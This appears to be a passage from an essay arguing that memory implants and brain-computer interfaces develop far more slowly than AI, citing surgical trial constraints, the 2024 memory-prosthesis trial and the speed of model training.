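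Another reply is that implants can be developed first for patients. People who are paralysed need better ways to communicate, and treating them pays for improvements that healthy people could use later. Surgeons already routinely implant electrodes to treat Parkinson's disease. The technology will therefore plausibly keep improving, but a device that restores speech won't necessarily help someone who can already talk.

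The argument about screens and keyboards is the strongest objection to brain-computer interfaces, and Zheng and Meister's evidence supports it. The argument doesn't apply to memory prostheses, because a screen can't help a person hold more in mind or form stronger memories. Bostrom considered the rat experiments impressive but asked how well the method would work with many more memories than two levers require. The mixed results of the 2024 trial suggest that this is still a problem.

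### Clinical trials and AI development

The programmer who hoped implants would arrive before advanced AI was writing when both seemed distant. The 2011 report on the rat device called human testing "still a distant goal". Human testing took another seven years, and the follow-up came six years after that, in 2024. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, a recent review, describes memory devices as "largely exploratory" because researchers don't fully understand how human memory works.

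By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, a year after the first human trial of the memory device. Seven years later, AI agents ported Bun in eleven days.

If we generously assume that a new generation of implants improves working memory by 37% every six years, and that the gains multiply, working memory would double in about thirteen years. By comparison, Kurzweil thought ordinary programming tools doubled productivity in six years.

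Implants are slow to develop largely because research on them depends on surgical patients, not because researchers lack ability. Ezzyat and colleagues recruited their 25 patients through six hospitals, and doctors placed the electrodes to find the source of the patients' seizures, not to study memory. An AI laboratory can train a small model overnight, discard it and train another. It can also copy a better model to thousands of machines at once, whereas every implant requires an operation.

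AI could speed up some of this. Researchers already use neural networks to decode brain signals, and people who have an implant can get a better decoder as a software update. But getting better electrodes requires another operation, and it takes years to learn whether a device is safe in the long term.
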